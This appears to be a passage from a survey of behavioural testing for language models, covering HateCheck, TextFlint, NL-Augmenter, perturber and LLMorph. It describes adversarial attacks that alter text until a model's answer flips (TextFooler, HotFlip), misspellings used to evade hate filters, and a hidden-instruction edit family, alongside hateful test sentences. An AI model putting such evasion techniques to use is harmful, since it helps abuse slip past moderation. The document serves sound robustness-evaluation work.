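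Developers can also describe the desired behaviour in the prompt of an instruction-tuned model. In *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) wrote a rule for each test in the CheckList and HateCheck sets, such as that typos in a question are irrelevant to the answer. They gave these rules to seven models, ranging from one with 80 million parameters to ChatGPT. The rules lowered the average score of the smaller models and raised that of models with about 3 billion parameters or more. ChatGPT improved on four of the five datasets, but no model improved on all of them. To test whether the benefit generalised, they removed the rule that applied to the test case and kept the others. The larger models still generalised to some extent to the behaviour that the missing rule described, and overfitting was much less of a problem than in training. Prompting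 does not change the model's parameters, so a developer can delete a harmful rule.

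## HateCheck: a full set of tests for one task

A tester who applies CheckList to a particular system still has to work out what matters for it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) did this in *HateCheck* for hate speech detection, in which a model labels a text as hateful or non-hateful. Online platforms use these models to moderate posts. Missing abuse leaves people exposed to it, while false alarms can silence people who object to it.

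Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at someone for belonging to one. Members of a protected group share a characteristic such as race, religion, sex, disability or sexual orientation. Under this definition, an insult unrelated to such a characteristic is abusive but not hateful.

### From interviews to 29 tests

Röttger and colleagues drew up a list of 59 possible tests from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs, most of which monitor and report online hate. Few of the interviewees had a technical background, but most had been targets of online hate. The researchers asked them what content they had seen moderation systems get wrong and what an ideal system would do, then turned the themes in their answers into tests.

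The interviewees' most common concern was counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose hate. Moderation systems can flag a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. One interviewee said people avoid legal trouble by phrasing hate as an opinion, or a threat as a statement of what ought to happen. Others described misspellings, such as digits in place of letters. A tester working only from CheckList's general list would probably think of negation and typos but might well miss counter-speech.

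Röttger and colleagues cut the list to 29 tests, each for one "functionality", or specific thing a detector should get right. Each functionality had to be testable with a single English text, which ruled out images and conversations, and had to have a clear right answer, which ruled out humour.

Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, so "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". Some of the harmless sentences negate a hateful statement, quote one to condemn it, or direct hostile words at an object. Others use reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves. The team asked members of the relevant groups whether these examples were realistic. Five of the hateful tests alter the spelling, as in "I haet immigrants", because people misspell words on purpose to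 get past filters. A detector should still flag these sentences.

Most of the sentences come from templates, which the team filled with slurs or with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The 460 templates produced 3,495 cases, and the team wrote another 406 individually. Five trained annotators then labelled each of the 3,901 cases. For 22 cases, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. Röttger and colleagues removed these and every other case from the same templates, so that no group would have fewer sentences than the rest. The final set has 3,728 cases, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 are not.

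### Four tests on the detectors of 2020

Röttger and colleagues tried the set on four detectors. Two were BERT models they had fine-tuned on different collections of tweets. The other two were commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, which they tested in December 2020 and January 2021. The table gives failure rates in percent on four of the harmless tests, with a hateful test in the first row for comparison.

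| Test | Example | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatred of a group (hateful) | I hate immigrants. | 11.4 | 9.3 | 1.4 | 92.1 |
| Positive statement | I love immigrants. | 78.3 | 47.1 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Negated hate | We shouldn't let immigrants suffer. | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 3.8 |
| Quoted hate | If you say "I hate gay people," then you are a bigot! | 73.4 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 20.2 |
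| Hostility to an object | I really can't stand cauliflower. | 12.3 | 15.4 | 4.6 | 0.0 |

Hostile wording alone did not usually trigger Perspective or the BERT models, which handled hostile statements about cauliflower correctly. They usually flagged sentences that combined hostile words with a mention of a protected group, even if the sentence rejected the hostility. The first BERT model also flagged most of the plainly positive statements about protected groups, so naming a group was often enough to trigger it.

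SiftNinja's low failure rates on harmless sentences mean little, because it missed 91% of the hateful cases. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because 68.8% of the cases are hateful. A program that flagged every text would score 68.8%, more than either BERT model (63.2% and 60.2%). Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on hateful and harmless cases. By that measure, the program would score 50%, while Perspective, the best of the four detectors, scores about 69%.

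The templates also let researchers compare groups on otherwise identical sentences. The first BERT model correctly classified 34.9% of the sentences about women and 69% to 74% of those about every other group. The second had the same architecture but did worst on sentences about disabled people, at 37.1%, so the training tweets probably caused much of the difference.

### Other languages and generated sentences

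*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. Native speakers wrote the cases by hand, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reports a total of 36,582. Each language has 27 tests, except Mandarin, which has 25. The developers dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for innocent words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. They also adapted the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) reused 28 of the original tests for Hindi and added six multilingual ones, on which all the tested models did very poorly. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers Southeast Asian languages for which little data exists. Tests for negation and quotation seem to transfer easily between languages, while those for slurs and spelling depend on the language.

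In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) replaced the templates with generated text. They told GPT-3.5 that it was a crowd worker composing messages for a hate speech project, and asked for messages in diverse styles and lengths that fitted a given functionality. They then used a natural language inference model to check the results. They left out the spelling tests because misspelling is not specific to hate speech.

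Generated messages can be more varied than HateCheck's sentences, which average fewer than nine words and often share a template, but the tester loses some control. A template produces the same sentence for all seven groups, so any difference in a detector's answers must come from the group's name. Generated messages about two groups may also differ in wording, length and tone. The labels are less certain when a model checks them, and leaving out misspellings removes a trick that several interviewees had mentioned.

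### Results on instruction-tuned models

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, ran the original 3,901 cases on three small instruction-tuned models. They asked each model to classify a text and answer only with 1 for hate speech or 0 for anything else. In most runs, the prompt began with one of several definitions of hate speech. The table gives failure rates in percent, averaged over the definitions, with Perspective's 2020 results for comparison.

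| Test | Perspective | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive statement | 46.0 | 14.7 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Negated hate | 96.2 | 37.0 | 8.3 | 22.0 |
| Quoted hate | 84.4 | 93.8 | 76.6 | 84.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 71.6 | 70.7 | 5.3 | 48.3 |
| Abuse of an individual | 15.4 | 62.1 | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| Implicit hate | 15.0 | 4.6 | 42.5 | 28.9 |
| Spaces added inside words | 26.0 | 7.8 | 33.0 | 24.8 |

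All three models did much better than Perspective on positive statements and negated hate, but did about as badly as Perspective on quoted hate. On the other tests, the results reflect how readily each model flags a text. Llama flagged too many texts. Mistral rarely flagged reclaimed slurs but missed 42.5% of implicit hate.

Changing the definition could shift this balance. Mistral failed 34.8% of the misleading harmless cases when it had no definition, and 23.3% with a definition that excluded attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. But its failure rate on misspelled hate rose from 20.8% to 29.2%.

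The best models of 2026 get nearly every HateCheck case right. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (*To Jev or Not?*, 2026) measured macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and weights both labels equally. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.974. Jev, a much cheaper service that picks from a list of answers, scored 0.960, and CoPE, a small model trained to apply moderation policies, scored 0.936. Four systems built on small Qwen models scored 0.48 to 0.78, so HateCheck still shows differences between models of that size.

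The definition in their prompt mentioned reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and negated hate, which warned the models about several of the traps. The warning probably explains little of Jev's success, because its score changed by only 0.1 points when they removed the definition. They did not test the GPT models without it.

In the main test of *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) asked four models from Chinese companies for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason, without giving them a definition. Balanced accuracy ranged from 95.3% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash to 96.6% for DeepSeek Flash. Even the lowest-scoring model could have made at most about 110 errors on the 1,165 harmless cases, whereas Perspective made 128 on negated hate alone. MiniMax still flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it.

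All four models were wrong on the same 26 cases. In 24 of these, the target was an individual or an unprotected group, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels these cases non-hateful because the insults aren't about a protected characteristic. The models had not been given that definition, so these failures seem to come more from a different definition of "hateful" than from misreading the sentences.

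The comparison between groups exposed a clearer fault. For each template t, Wang and Song set e_tg to 1 if the model mislabelled the sentence about group g, and to 0 otherwise. With T as the set of templates, the excess error for that group is

$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left(e_{tg}-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{h\neq g}e_{th}\right)$$

This is the error rate for one group minus the average for the other six on the same sentences. For hateful sentences about women, the difference was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek. Hy4's stated reason for not flagging "I really can't stand women like you" was that it expressed personal dislike of an individual. Either reading is defensible, but Hy4 was inconsistent, because it classified the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group.

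Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt only reduced Hy4's gap for women to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be chance. Hy4 also missed 13 sentences about immigrants that it had caught without the definition, on the grounds that the definition did not list immigrants. The definition lists national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, so the test may be wrong to count some of these as failures.

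Wang and Song also used HateCheck's links between related cases to form 2,046 pairs. The edit changes the correct label in 600 of them and preserves it in 1,446. The share of pairs with both answers correct was almost exactly what independent errors would produce, so scoring pairs added little to ordinary accuracy. But Hy4's errors did tend to occur together. When it missed a hateful sentence about women, it often missed the misspelled version too.

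High scores on short template sentences are weak evidence of how well a system handles real posts. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs, but missed implicit hate. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight models and moderation systems, including GPT-4o and LlamaGuard 3, on 300 social media posts containing slurs. None reliably agreed with members of the relevant communities about which uses were reclaimed. These systems are older than the ones Wang and Song tested, so newer ones may do better.

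### Whether models have already seen the tests

Röttger and colleagues published all their cases and labels, so developers may have trained models on them, perhaps by accident. Such training, known as contamination, could raise scores without making a model better on real posts, as happened when Luz de Araujo and Roth deliberately trained BERT on HateCheck. Outsiders often can't check for contamination. *HateModerate* (2023) notes, for example, that OpenAI and Google had not released the training sets of their moderation services. Paschalides and colleagues also say they don't know whether their models were trained on the data.

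Melis and colleagues suspected contamination in Llama-3-8B because its macro-F1 on HateCheck was 0.85 with no definition and only 0.77 with HateCheck's own. This is weak evidence, because the model also did best without a definition on a set of real social media comments, though that set is public too. A model that had memorised the labels would also be unlikely to fail 94% of the quotation cases. Memorised labels would not easily explain Hy4's errors on women either, since the correct label is the same for all seven groups. However, a model could have been trained on the sentences without their labels, or on only part of the test set.

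A quiz can check for memorised text by having the model pick out an original item from versions with a few words changed. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) used this method on a collection of queer slang from the internet. The estimated contamination was 0% for Qwen3-32B and between 57% and 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The quiz would be hard to use on HateCheck, because changing one word of "I hate immigrants" often produces another case from the same set. A model has also probably seen ordinary sentences like "I love immigrants" outside HateCheck. A more direct check would be to write new sentences for the same 29 tests, keep them private and see whether the scores fall.

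## Libraries of text edits: TextFlint, NL-Augmenter and perturber

Libraries of text edits are collections of small programs that each take a text and return an altered version. The tester supplies the texts, which can come from any labelled dataset, whereas HateCheck is a fixed set of sentences for one task. CheckList sorts its tests by language skill, while these libraries sort mainly by what an edit does to the text. They can produce thousands of cases in minutes, but it is harder to check whether each edited text still has the answer that the test expects.

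### TextFlint: edits sorted by size and by task

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a library of 80 edits for English and Chinese text, sorted into character, word and sentence edits. A character edit changes letters within words, for example by imitating typos or the mistakes of software that reads scanned pages ("l1ke" for "like"). A word edit might replace a word with a synonym or contract "will not" to "won't". A sentence edit changes the whole sentence, for example by translating it into another language and back. The boundaries are loose, since adding a single adverb counts as a sentence edit.

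TextFlint also sorts its edits by task. Twenty are general, and the other sixty are each designed for particular tasks among the twelve the library covers. One of the sixty turns "There is an apple on the desk" into "There is an imponderable on the desk". The new sentence is close to nonsense, but it can still test a program that labels words as nouns or verbs, because "apple" and "imponderable" are both nouns here.

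Other edits need even more knowledge of the task. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a model classifies a reviewer's opinion of one particular thing, such as the burgers in "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries". Changing the review to "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" makes the right answer negative, while changing it to "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries" leaves it positive. Both edits swap one opinion word for its opposite, so the tester cannot tell from the size of the edit which answer to expect.

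Besides these edits, which Gui and colleagues call transformations, TextFlint offers subpopulations and adversarial attacks. A transformation follows a rule that doesn't depend on the model under test, so every model can receive the same edited text. A subpopulation is an unedited part of the dataset, such as the longest fifth of the texts, and the tester checks whether the model does worse on it. On natural language inference, for example, eight models averaged 88.1% on the shortest fifth and 85.3% on the longest.

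An adversarial attack tries one edit after another, guided by the model's output scores, until the answer changes. Its success rate is the share of texts for which it finds an edit that works. This rate is usually much higher than the failure rate for a single fixed edit, and the two are not comparable.

### How TextFlint checks an edited text

A part of the software called the validator computes five measures for each edited text:

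- perplexity, or how improbable the text is according to GPT-2;
- the share of words that the edit replaced;
- the edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into the other;
- the similarity between numerical representations of the two texts, which a sentence encoder produces;
- BLEU, the measure of word overlap from machine translation.

A tester can use these to discard bad edits, but all five can miss a reversal of meaning. For example, removing "not" from "the dinner was not good" reverses its meaning but leaves a fluent sentence with nearly all the same words.

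For each edit in each task, Gui and colleagues also had three native speakers score 100 pairs of original and edited texts, about 50,000 texts in total. The speakers rated each text from 1 to 5 for grammar and for plausibility, meaning that it is reasonable and sounds like a native speaker wrote it. Typos in restaurant reviews lowered the average grammar score from 3.89 to 3.17 but hardly affected plausibility. Gui and colleagues conclude that people find the edited texts acceptable.

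Neither rating measures whether an edit changes the right answer. When the library replaced words in restaurant reviews with their antonyms, the plausibility score was 4.03, against 4.09 for the originals, because a review can say the opposite of what the customer wrote and still be plausible.

### What TextFlint found in BERT-era models

Gui and colleagues ran more than 67,000 evaluations on 95 models and systems. The table gives scores in percent, averaged over eight to ten models of the time. The scores are accuracy in the sentiment and inference rows and F1 in the others. Named entity recognition means finding names in a text and labelling them as people, places and so on.

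| Task | Edit | Right answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect-based sentiment | Reverse the opinion in question | changes | 86.8 | 31.2 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | Reverse the other opinions | stays | 87.8 | 67.7 |
| Named entities | Misspell the names | stays | 91.8 | 82.7 |
| Named entities | Use a name of another category | changes | 91.1 | 44.3 |
| Reading comprehension | Move the answer within the passage | stays | 83.7 | 82.6 |
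| Reading comprehension | Add a distracting sentence | stays | 83.1 | 32.5 |
| Natural language inference | Replace words with synonyms | stays | 87.2 | 80.7 |
| Natural language inference | Replace a word with its antonym | changes | 88.6 | 65.3 |

These figures come from older models and are little guide to current ones. They do show that the size of an edit is only loosely related to the drop in score. Synonyms and antonyms are both word edits, but synonyms lowered scores by 6.5 points and antonyms by 23.3. Apart from the distracting sentence, the largest losses came from edits that changed the right answer, where the models often reacted too little. Gui and colleagues report all of these losses as a lack of robustness, so readers can't tell over-sensitivity from over-stability using the headline figures alone.

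They also report that two edits together can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, but their example seems to use a wrong figure. TENER, a model for finding names, lost 45.6 points when they combined misspellings with unfamiliar names. They give its separate losses as 11.0 for misspellings and 20.2 for unfamiliar names, but the 20.2 seems to belong to a different model. Elsewhere in the paper, TENER loses 35.7 points on unfamiliar names, which brings the sum of its separate losses to 46.7, slightly more than the combined loss. On average over ten models, the combined loss was 32.2 points, less than the sum of the separate losses (26.7 and 13.6), so the effects overlapped.

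Finally, Gui and colleagues retrained ten sentiment models on edited reviews and report a large improvement. On reviews with the target opinion reversed, average accuracy rose from 30.0% to 45.0%. Part of this gain is an illusion. Suppose that a program gives every review the same one of the three labels, and that this label is right for a share p of the reviews. Its accuracy is p. Its F1 score is 2p/(1+p) for that label and zero for the other two, so its macro-F1, the average of the three, is

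$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac{2p}{3(1+p)}$$

Retraining raised the accuracy of MGAN, a 2018 model, from 15.0% to 76.26%, with a macro-F1 of 28.84%. The formula gives the same macro-F1 for p = 0.7626, so the retrained model almost certainly gave every review the same label. On the same test, a BERT model fell from 38.0% to 16.76%, with a macro-F1 of 9.57%. That also fits the formula, though BERT seems to have used a different label from MGAN.

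### NL-Augmenter: a collection built by volunteers

Gui and colleagues designed TextFlint's edits themselves, whereas Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021) collected the edits in *NL-Augmenter* from other researchers. They held a workshop where participants submitted Python code instead of papers. Each submission had to include test cases that showed what the edit did, and everyone whose code passed review became a co-author. The paper had more than a hundred authors, and the library had 117 transformations and 23 filters.

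Dhole and colleagues did not require edits to keep exactly the same meaning. They also accepted human mistakes, slang, regional variation and artificial changes that a person can still decode. The library therefore includes typos, synonyms and changes of date format, as well as Pig Latin, simple ciphers and the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. It also has filters, which check whether each text has a given property, such as being toxic or containing a number, and so divide a dataset in the same way as TextFlint's subpopulations.

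A single hierarchy would have been hard to impose on so many contributors. Dhole and colleagues used tags, so one edit can appear under many headings. Some tags give the edit's purpose, tasks, languages and linguistic level, such as character, word or syntax. Others describe the output, including whether the edit preserves meaning, grammar, readability and naturalness. The rest describe the program, such as whether it follows rules or uses a model. A script collected some tags from the code, but people had to assign most of the output tags by hand.

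The contributors then tested edits on four widely used models (three versions of RoBERTa and one of BERT). They edited a random fifth of each validation set and recorded how many points the score fell. They did not test every edit on every model, so the averages cover varying numbers of edits.

| Tag | Edits tested | Short film reviews | Quora pairs | Inference | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
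| Character | 1 or 2 | −16.5 | −12.5 | −31.0 | −26.0 |
| Word form | 2 | −25.5 | −21.5 | −28.5 | −4.5 |
| Word choice | 25 to 30 | −5.8 | −5.0 | −4.4 | −2.4 |
| Meaning always preserved | 19 to 22 | −9.8 | −7.4 | −11.2 | −9.9 |
| Meaning possibly changed | 17 to 20 | −5.5 | −5.2 | −4.8 | −1.5 |

Dhole and colleagues conclude that changes to characters and word forms hurt performance far more than changes of word choice. They are probably right about which does more harm, but their evidence is weak. The 31-point loss on inference comes from a single edit. The character edits also altered nearly every text, while the word edits altered only about two thirds, so the word edits had fewer chances to hurt performance.

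The last two rows are more surprising, because edits that supposedly keep the meaning hurt the models more than edits that might change it. Dhole and colleagues suspect that contributors applied the tags inconsistently, and also suggest that models rely on surface forms that often go with a particular label. Both explanations could be true. Replacing letters with look-alikes leaves a text readable for people but can destroy the strings a model learned from, and it lowered accuracy from 94% to 56% on short film reviews and from 91% to 47% on inference.

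At least one result must be an error, because an edit that added material to the short film reviews has a recorded loss of 94 points even though it changed none of the sentences. Dhole and colleagues call their analysis shallow and say each edit needs a separate study. They also found that an edit did not necessarily cause trouble on the tasks contributors had recommended it for.

The collection has still been a useful source of code. CRFM, the Stanford centre that develops the HELM evaluation software, refers users to NL-Augmenter for details of its Chinese synonym edit.

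### How many automatic edits survive a human check

Dhole and colleagues had reason to distrust the label "meaning-preserving". A year earlier, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two well-known attacks that replace words with synonyms until a classifier's output changes. People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The paper proposed a minimum average of 4, but TextFooler scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found that 38% of the edits introduced errors.

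In one case, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack. But "baffling" and "sappy" are criticisms, so the classifier was arguably right both times and the reported failure was a false positive.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. The original accepted a replacement word if the cosine similarity between its vector and the old word's was at least 0.5, where 1 means the same direction. They raised this minimum to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the whole texts and added the grammar checker. Average ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. The attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews, and by 71 to 88 percentage points across five datasets.

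Most of the attack's apparent success therefore came from lax rules about what counts as a synonym. The stricter version may understate the problem, since such high limits probably also reject many valid replacements. Some valid edits did fool the model. For example, BERT changed its classification of a negative review to positive when "Skip the film" became "Skip the films".

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, checked a wider range of attacks while building a test set from GLUE, a collection of language tasks. They report in their abstract that around 90% of the automatically generated examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but their procedure does not support this. They first discarded examples that fooled one model but not two others, and word edits that altered more than 15% of the words. This removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone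 had read them, even though an example that fools only one model may still be a valid sentence.

Five people then labelled each remaining example, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if at least four chose the original label. Between 30% and 40% of the examples failed because fewer than four annotators agreed, and another 20% to 30% failed because the label had changed. The annotators therefore rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the examples they saw, which is still a serious problem for any study that uses such edits without checking them.

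Typos did better than synonyms in this test. On short film reviews, annotators' agreement before filtering was 0.50 for typos and between 0.12 and 0.29 for the other attacks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Readers can usually tell what the writer meant despite a typo, but a poor synonym may change a sentence's meaning without looking like an error.

### perturber: 68 edits in eleven families

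perturber, which IBM Research released in October 2026, is for instruction-tuned models and the prompts that people send them. Tran built it because each study tends to program its own edits, so results for "typos" in two papers may come from different changes. The software applies one named edit at a time. For edits that don't need a language model, the same text, settings and random seed always give the same result. A tester who wants several edits applies them in sequence, and the order matters. If "hello world" first gets capitals and then loses its space, it becomes "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives "Helloworld".

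The library also includes an optional set of ten edits that reproduce those of Brittlebench, a separate robustness study. The library's own 68 edits fall into eleven families. The last column of the table shows whether TextFlint or NL-Augmenter already had something similar.

| Family | Example | Counterpart in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The text stays as it is | not an edit |
| Word-level | "don't" becomes "dont" | yes |
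| Character | "hello" becomes "h3ll0" | yes |
| Formatting | A numbered list becomes a bulleted one | only for spacing |
| Schema | The permitted values in a JSON Schema change order | **none** |
| Normalisation | "e.g." becomes "for example" | yes |
| Padding | Blank lines appear before and after the text | **none** |
| Context | An opening phrase says how eager the user is to know | **none** |
| Paraphrasing | "The quick brown fox jumps" becomes "The swift brown fox leaps" | yes |
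| Reasoning | "It is possible" becomes "It is not impossible" | in part |
| Adversarial | Hidden instructions (out of scope) | **none** |

Tran's scope covers natural edits that a user could make and that keep the text's meaning. It excludes probes that hide instructions in a text because they add a new request, though they remain available for security testing.

The new families reflect how people use models now. People often paste in prompts with stray quotation marks or line breaks at either end. A BERT classifier received one sentence and returned a label, so there was little reason to test the blank lines around that sentence. The older edit closest to padding is probably TextFlint's addition of extra punctuation.

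JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data, and a JSON Schema lists the fields and values that a valid document may contain. Some software forces a model to write only what the schema allows, usually in the order the schema lists the fields. If a schema lists "reasoning" before "answer", the model writes its reasoning first. Swapping the two fields leaves the same documents valid, but the model then has to write its answer before any reasoning. A developer might make this change while tidying up code, without expecting it to matter.

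### Measuring whether perturber's edits keep the meaning

Tran tested whether the edits preserved meaning by having Llama-3.3-70B judge 313 pairs of original and edited texts. Because a judge could score well by approving texts that had barely changed, Tran also measured the edit distance of each pair, scaled by length. The median distance was 0.13 for in-scope character edits and reached 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, so the edits did alter the text.

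The judge rated every pair from the formatting, normalisation and padding families as having the same meaning, a score of 1.00. Word-level edits scored 0.74, and all in-scope edits together averaged 0.67. As a control, Tran included the out-of-scope edits, which change the content. These scored 0.15, so the judge was not approving everything.

All of these figures come from six short input texts, as Tran acknowledges. Only one or two of the six were in JSON, so the low score for schema edits means almost nothing. Character and context edits also scored low, which Tran attributes to the edits themselves. For example, a phrase about the user's feelings adds to the message even if the question stays the same.

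Edit distance can't correct the judge's mistakes, because it measures only how much of the text changed. In one example, an edit from the reasoning family turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge accepted the two as equivalent, though the second doesn't seem to ask for the name of a city. Word-level edits scored 0.74. If the judge is roughly right, about a quarter of those edited texts no longer say the same thing as the originals, and a model that answers some of them differently may be correct.

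### Flips that a stable average hides

Tran's swaps of confusable words, such as "off" for "of", barely lowered average accuracy but flipped around fifty answers on each model. Simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. Let b be the number of right answers that the edit breaks, r the number of wrong answers that it repairs, and N the number of questions. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=\frac{r-b}{N},\qquad \text{flip rate}=\frac{r+b}{N}$$

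A loss of 0.85 percentage points on 1,172 questions means that the edit broke about 10 more answers (b) than it repaired (r). If b and r add up to 50, the edit broke about 30 answers and repaired about 20. The change in accuracy reflects only the difference of 10, because the other 40 flips cancel out.

With a single model, even the difference of 10 could be due to chance. If each of the fifty flips were equally likely to go either way, the difference between b and r would have a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. A tester who looked only at accuracy could reasonably conclude that the edit has no effect, even though about 4% of the answers flipped.

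Tran gives figures for three other edits. Realistic typos lowered average accuracy by 2.30 points, stretched words like "isss" by 1.88 and doubled spaces by 0.34. Realistic typos lowered accuracy more than confused words did, but without the flip counts we can't tell which of the two made the answers less stable.

The repaired answers are also a bad sign, because a model that gets a question right only after someone has misspelled it probably can't answer it reliably. Some of the fifty flips may be legitimate. The judge confirmed that the meaning was the same in Tran's published examples, but swapping one real word for another could change the meaning of some of the other questions.

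### Whether changed tokens explain the damage

Tran's catalogue gives a reason why each edit might affect a model, usually that it changes the sequence of tokens the model receives without changing the meaning. But under log-likelihood scoring, a model that receives the same tokens computes the same probabilities, so any edit that changes the answer must also change the tokens. The explanation therefore doesn't separate harmful edits from harmless ones. Tran makes no claim about which property of the text causes the harm, and notes that a confused word flipped an answer even when the number of tokens stayed at 20.

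The experiment by Zheng and colleagues counts against the more testable claim that unfamiliar tokens themselves hurt performance, at least as a general explanation. Instruction-tuned models kept most of their performance when the text was unchanged and only its split into tokens differed. In arithmetic and code, some models even did better when the pieces were more meaningful than the tokenizer's own.

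However, results for English may not hold for other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares the usual way of splitting text into tokens with random splits and splits into single characters, and as its title indicates, the effect depends on the language.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) examines what different edits do inside a model, using 300 Wikipedia passages, four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The table shows results for the smallest GPT-2 with 30% of the characters, words or tokens edited. Surprise is the average negative log-probability per token, which was 3.92 for clean text. Divergence is the edit distance between the model's continuations of the clean and edited text, from 0 (identical) to 1.

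| Edit | Surprise | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 7.21 | 0.88 |
| Keyboard typos | 7.19 | 0.80 |
| Random tokens | 8.57 | 0.58 |
| Random words | 7.38 | 0.57 |
| Synonyms | 5.43 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 6.02 | 0.39 |

The shuffling row is the most useful for testing the claim about tokens. Shuffling rearranges part of the passage but keeps exactly the same tokens, and the model's output still changed a good deal. Losing word order can therefore do damage even when no tokens are new or oddly split.

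The ranking of the other edits is harder to interpret. Editing 30% of characters is far more destructive than editing 30% of words, since a five-letter word has only a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of staying unchanged. The measure of surprise also seems to include the edited tokens, and random tokens are hard to predict. The worst edit differs between the two measures.

A second experiment shows that the choice of replacement token matters. HotFlip is an attack that uses the model's gradients to estimate how each possible replacement would affect its predictions. At each chosen position, Chan and colleagues tried 50 promising tokens and kept the one that increased surprise most. For comparison, they put random tokens in the same positions, so the number and position of the changes can't explain any difference in the results. At the 30% setting, surprise in the smallest GPT-2 was 11.03 with HotFlip and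 8.52 with random tokens, and divergence was 0.64 compared with 0.57. HotFlip did more damage on all six models, both at this setting and at 5%.

Internal measurements also differ between edits that all change tokens. Chan and colleagues estimated how many independent directions the model's activations (its internal values) vary in. At higher edit rates, typos and random characters lowered this number in the early layers, while random tokens raised it more than any other edit. They also compared the activations for clean and edited text directly, and typos and random characters gave the least similarity. But a typo usually adds tokens, which shifts the position of every later token. The fortieth token of the clean text may then correspond to the forty-third of the edited text, and the comparison can't separate this shift from a real change in how the model processes the text.

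To find out which parts of the model are involved, they used activation patching. They ran the smallest GPT-2 on edited text, but replaced the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between positions, with its output on the clean text. If O is a measure such as surprise, the recovery is

$$\text{recovery}=100\times\frac{O_{\text{patched}}-O_{\text{edited}}}{O_{\text{clean}}-O_{\text{edited}}}$$

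so 100 means that restoring this one head undid all the damage. They could do this only for random tokens and shuffling, where the positions still line up. Across the 144 heads, recovery of surprise went with how strongly a head tends to copy the tokens it attends to. After they controlled for the head's layer and the size of its weights, the rank correlation was 0.73 for random tokens and 0.51 for shuffling.

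Chan and colleagues don't claim that copying causes the recovery, because heads with a large overall influence on the output could produce the same correlation. The experiment also left out typos, the edit most often explained by tokens. The models were small and the test had no right or wrong answers, so the experiment can't establish why writing "off" instead of "of" makes a model choose snow over wind.

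## LLMorph: rules from software testing run on GPT-4 and Llama 3

A library such as perturber supplies edits, but the tester has to decide how a model should respond to them. Cho and colleagues instead collected metamorphic relations, which pair each edit with an expected output. They built LLMorph, a tool that runs 36 of these relations on language models, and checked a sample of the reported failures by hand. Nearly four in ten of these were false positives, which affects how to interpret the study's other results.

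### A catalogue of 191 relations

Cho and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers from January 1998 to June 2024 that mentioned metamorphic testing together with language models or natural language processing. From the 1,024 results, they kept papers that tested a language system and explicitly stated the relations they used, but excluded those that tested only for fairness or bias. After following up references, they had 44 papers, all from 2018 or later, from which they collected 191 relations for 24 tasks.

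The catalogue lists each relation with its task and its expected output.

| Expected output | Task | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Question answering | Repeat the question mark |
| Different | Question answering | Change "before" to "after" |
| Stronger | Sentiment analysis | Change a full stop to an exclamation mark |
| Opposite | Relation extraction | Swap the two people in "X is the parent of Y" |

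The most common expected output is "same", followed by "different". A few relations are more elaborate. For example, if a tester adds positive sentences to a review one at a time, the sentiment should become gradually more positive.

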